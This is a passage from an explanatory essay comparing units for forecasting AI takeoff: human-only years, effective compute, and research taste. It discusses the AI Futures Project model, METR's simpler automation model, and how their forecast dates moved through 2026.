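The formula also works backwards. If research starts at the pace of January 2026, 118 human-only years would improve software by 2.3 to 5.9 orders of magnitude, which is only 2 to 5 years of progress at recent rates. The takeoff forecast's median is therefore much closer to Davidson and Houlden's than it appears from the numbers, since both describe a few years of ordinary progress happening in about one year.

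Disagreement over how much research has already been done weakens this conversion. At a starting pace of fivefold a year, METR's values of β imply that all past research amounts to between 0.6 and 2 years of work at the present level of effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 10 years. With their guess and the same starting pace, 118 human-only years would raise efficiency by about 18 orders of magnitude, or 16 years of progress at recent rates. That far exceeds the trillionfold limit on software efficiency in Davidson's model, so the guess of 10 years fits poorly with such fast software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland could reply that efficiency is the wrong measure of what the staff achieves.

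Davidson and Houlden's figures are also uncertain, because the room left to improve software limits how big an explosion can be, and that room is hard to estimate. To estimate it, one of them interviewed various people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the results. Replying to a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

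The word "recent" also needs a date. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed since October 2025, as METR's study of the company suggests, the gap of 2.7 years at the old pace is 1.35 years at the new one. A forecaster who keeps updating the baseline would see the gap shrink even if the same amount of work remained. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this by using progress in 2024 as its baseline.

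### Effective compute

Converting both kinds of years into orders of magnitude of effective compute avoids having to choose one kind as the standard. Davidson roughly equates three years of recent progress with about three to four orders of magnitude. METR's growth rates give 3.3 over the same three years, and Anthropic's older estimate of 35-fold growth a year would give 4.6. The rate depends heavily on who measures it and over what period.

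The unit comes from forecasts of when general AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors reduced the problem to a division, much like the takeoff forecast. She guessed how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then divided the distance from existing AIs, such as GPT-3 with its 10^23 operations, by the growth in effective compute. (The division works on a log scale, because the growth is exponential.)

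Cotra's median was in the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 model added the speedup from AI doing AI research, which Astral Codex Ten says moved the median from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the same model with Davidson's settings, and reports that both computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Forecasters could make this correction by replacing only the growth rates, without changing the unit.

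It is much harder to estimate how much more capable an order of magnitude of effective compute makes AI. METR's simpler model requires an assumption about how the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute. Kwa guesses that raising this share from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. On the curve he uses, going from 50% to 99% then takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude. That is 2.7 to 7.5 years at recent growth rates, and this range doesn't include any disagreement about how fast effective compute grows.

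AI Futures Project considers benchmarks a better guide to the exchange rate than the brain. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach the horizon needed for an automated coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. But nobody knows what horizon that is, or whether longer horizons get easier to reach. METR found that changing only the parameter for how quickly they get easier could move the automated coder's arrival in AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2049.

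Even a good exchange rate for coding is little help in measuring the gaps that come after coding. Effective compute is the natural unit for the supply side of a forecast, but takeoff milestones are defined by research ability, so a forecaster still has to work out how much effective compute each one requires.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model from AI Futures Project measures supply in effective compute and the milestones in research taste, so it doesn't require an estimate of how long human researchers would take to cross any gap.

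The simulation starts with projections of the leading company's chips and human staff. The company's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. The model uses this to calculate how much of the coding AI can do and how good the AI's research taste is. Better coding lets the company run experiments faster, and better taste gets more value from each one. The model combines these gains with the supply of chips for experiments to calculate the company's research effort, which improves software at a rate that falls as ideas get harder to find. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

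The scale for taste has to extend past the best human. The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment they select, and the unit is the distance between a company's median and top researchers. The size of that distance and the speed at which AI moves along the scale come from the same surveys and historical records as the parameter M.

A milestone is then a point on the scale, and its date is when the simulated AI reaches that point. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the top human. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice the median-to-top distance above that.

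Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has the research taste of a median researcher and needs 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute to match the best. At the recent pace of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, it becomes an SAR after 16 months. Becoming an SIAR requires 3 more orders of magnitude, which takes another 32 months. If AI help makes effective compute grow twice as fast throughout, the times fall to 8 and 16 months. The real simulation recalculates the pace continuously as the AI improves.

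Such a model could still produce a figure in human-only years. One would hold staff and chips fixed at their levels at one milestone, remove AI's contribution to research, and run the simulation until the next milestone. The figure would then be derived from assumptions about research taste and diminishing returns rather than used to set them.

That is the main reason to prefer the new method. The takeoff forecast based its returns to research on a guess about the first few human-only years, an estimate AI Futures Project now calls crude. The group also prefers taste to Davidson and Houlden's measure, which converts all progress into an equivalent number of parallel workers. It considers parallel workers a much less natural measure because it expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better taste.

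Taste has two drawbacks as a unit. It doesn't show whether an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly can also collect good data or judge messy results. And because artificial superintelligence (ASI) must excel at every cognitive task, the model has to translate research ability into general ability. The group describes this translation as very rough.

### A slower takeoff with fewer extremes

The new model's median takeoff is slower than the 2025 forecast's, but it still gives a 38% chance that the time from superhuman coder to ASI is at most the old median. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?") reports headline dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for ASI, a gap of a little over three years. The 2025 forecast had 13 months between superhuman coder and ASI.

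Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Very fast takeoffs became less likely too, and an August 2026 change reduced their chance further by requiring the company to train a new AI before it can use a software improvement.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of getting there in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because he thought AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. He called the model the best available but trusted it less for takeoff than for the dates of earlier milestones.

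He also questioned one of its results, that an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. If the automated coder comes late, the world will have far more chips by then, and AIs that can suddenly improve how those chips are used might take off extremely fast.

The later start dates and the slower takeoff had different explanations. 一色 attributes the delay to physical limits such as shortages of power, data centres and chips. AI Futures Project compares the two models at their median settings, where the arrival of the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in chips and staff accounts for about one of those five years. Counting experiment compute as an input adds about another year, and changed parameters add about one more. A smaller speedup from the AIs that precede the superhuman coder adds the remaining two.

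### How the dates moved in 2026

The model's dates then moved back towards 2027 over the following year:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

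The last row uses a harder milestone than the other rows, so the shift in November was larger than the dates alone show. In August, Kokotajlo gave an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The April changes came mostly from coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's revised time horizons and added newly tested models. They also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one year. His date moved partly because AI was improving faster and partly because he had lowered this requirement.

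By August the group wanted a method that did not need such a finish line. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

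The full model gave similar dates whether the authors based it on time horizons, uplift or revenue, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Lifland's 80% interval in August still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the speedup of 1.7 later inferred from METR's study of Anthropic had less than a 4% chance. In November Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for an SAR in these was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

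Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is right, but the model may be wrong if it gave the observation less than a 4% chance. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a serious flaw at 10%, and that a better model would have given the observation a 30% chance. The observation would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a flaw, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

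They therefore also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for an SAR, depending on whether they included uncertainty about the parameters. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. These methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late, though the employees may be overestimating their productivity. The forecasters expected an SAR in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI would beat top experts at nearly every cognitive task before 2028.

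thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and also thinks that many of these forecasters should have moved months earlier, on the strength of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

Within a year, the group's median forecasts moved several years later and then came most of the way back. The dates are not yet stable, although a model with measurable inputs makes it easy to see why they moved.

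### A simpler model that stops before takeoff

Kwa built METR's simpler model because he found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizons. His model has 8 parameters. It leaves out research taste and tracks only the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers concentrate on the rest and are always the bottleneck, so if AI can do a share f of the tasks, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive.

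Kwa estimated that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.3 to 2. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032 (METR gives both the middle and the end of the year). He deliberately made several assumptions conservative, such as that AI never completely automates the last task. He still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

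The model cannot predict how fast progress will be after that. At 99% automation, labour is 100 times as productive, but research output in Kwa's formula depends mostly on computing power. Labour has an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold gain raises output by a factor of only 1.6 to 5 with the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an SAR a multiplier of 25, mainly because it chooses experiments better and gets more out of the same chips. Kwa's model does not include that gain, so he presents it as a forecast of when an automated coder or an SAR will arrive, not of the time from there to ASI.

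### Matching the unit to the question

Years of progress at recent rates are the best of these units for a government that wants to know how much change to expect in a year. An official can look back at the last three years and ask how well the department would have coped if all that progress had happened in one. An official told to expect 118 human-only years would probably picture much more change than either forecast implies.

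Effective compute is useful for questions about hardware, such as how much a treaty freezing the supply of chips would slow progress. On METR's growth rates, the freeze would cut growth in effective compute from 13-fold a year to at most 5-fold, so a gap of three orders of magnitude would take at least 4.3 years instead of 2.7. It would probably take longer, since software progress also depends on chips for experiments. Human-only years cannot be used to measure the effect of the freeze, because their definition already includes it.

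The taste model is better for estimating dates because new measurements can correct it. Its worst weakness, which the takeoff forecast shares, is that no one has yet observed an AI with better research taste than the best humans.

Human-only years remain useful for the first gap because a forecaster can compare what a superhuman coder still lacks with similar past problems. That comparison has no obvious equivalent in orders of magnitude of effective compute, or on a scale of taste that assumes steady progress.
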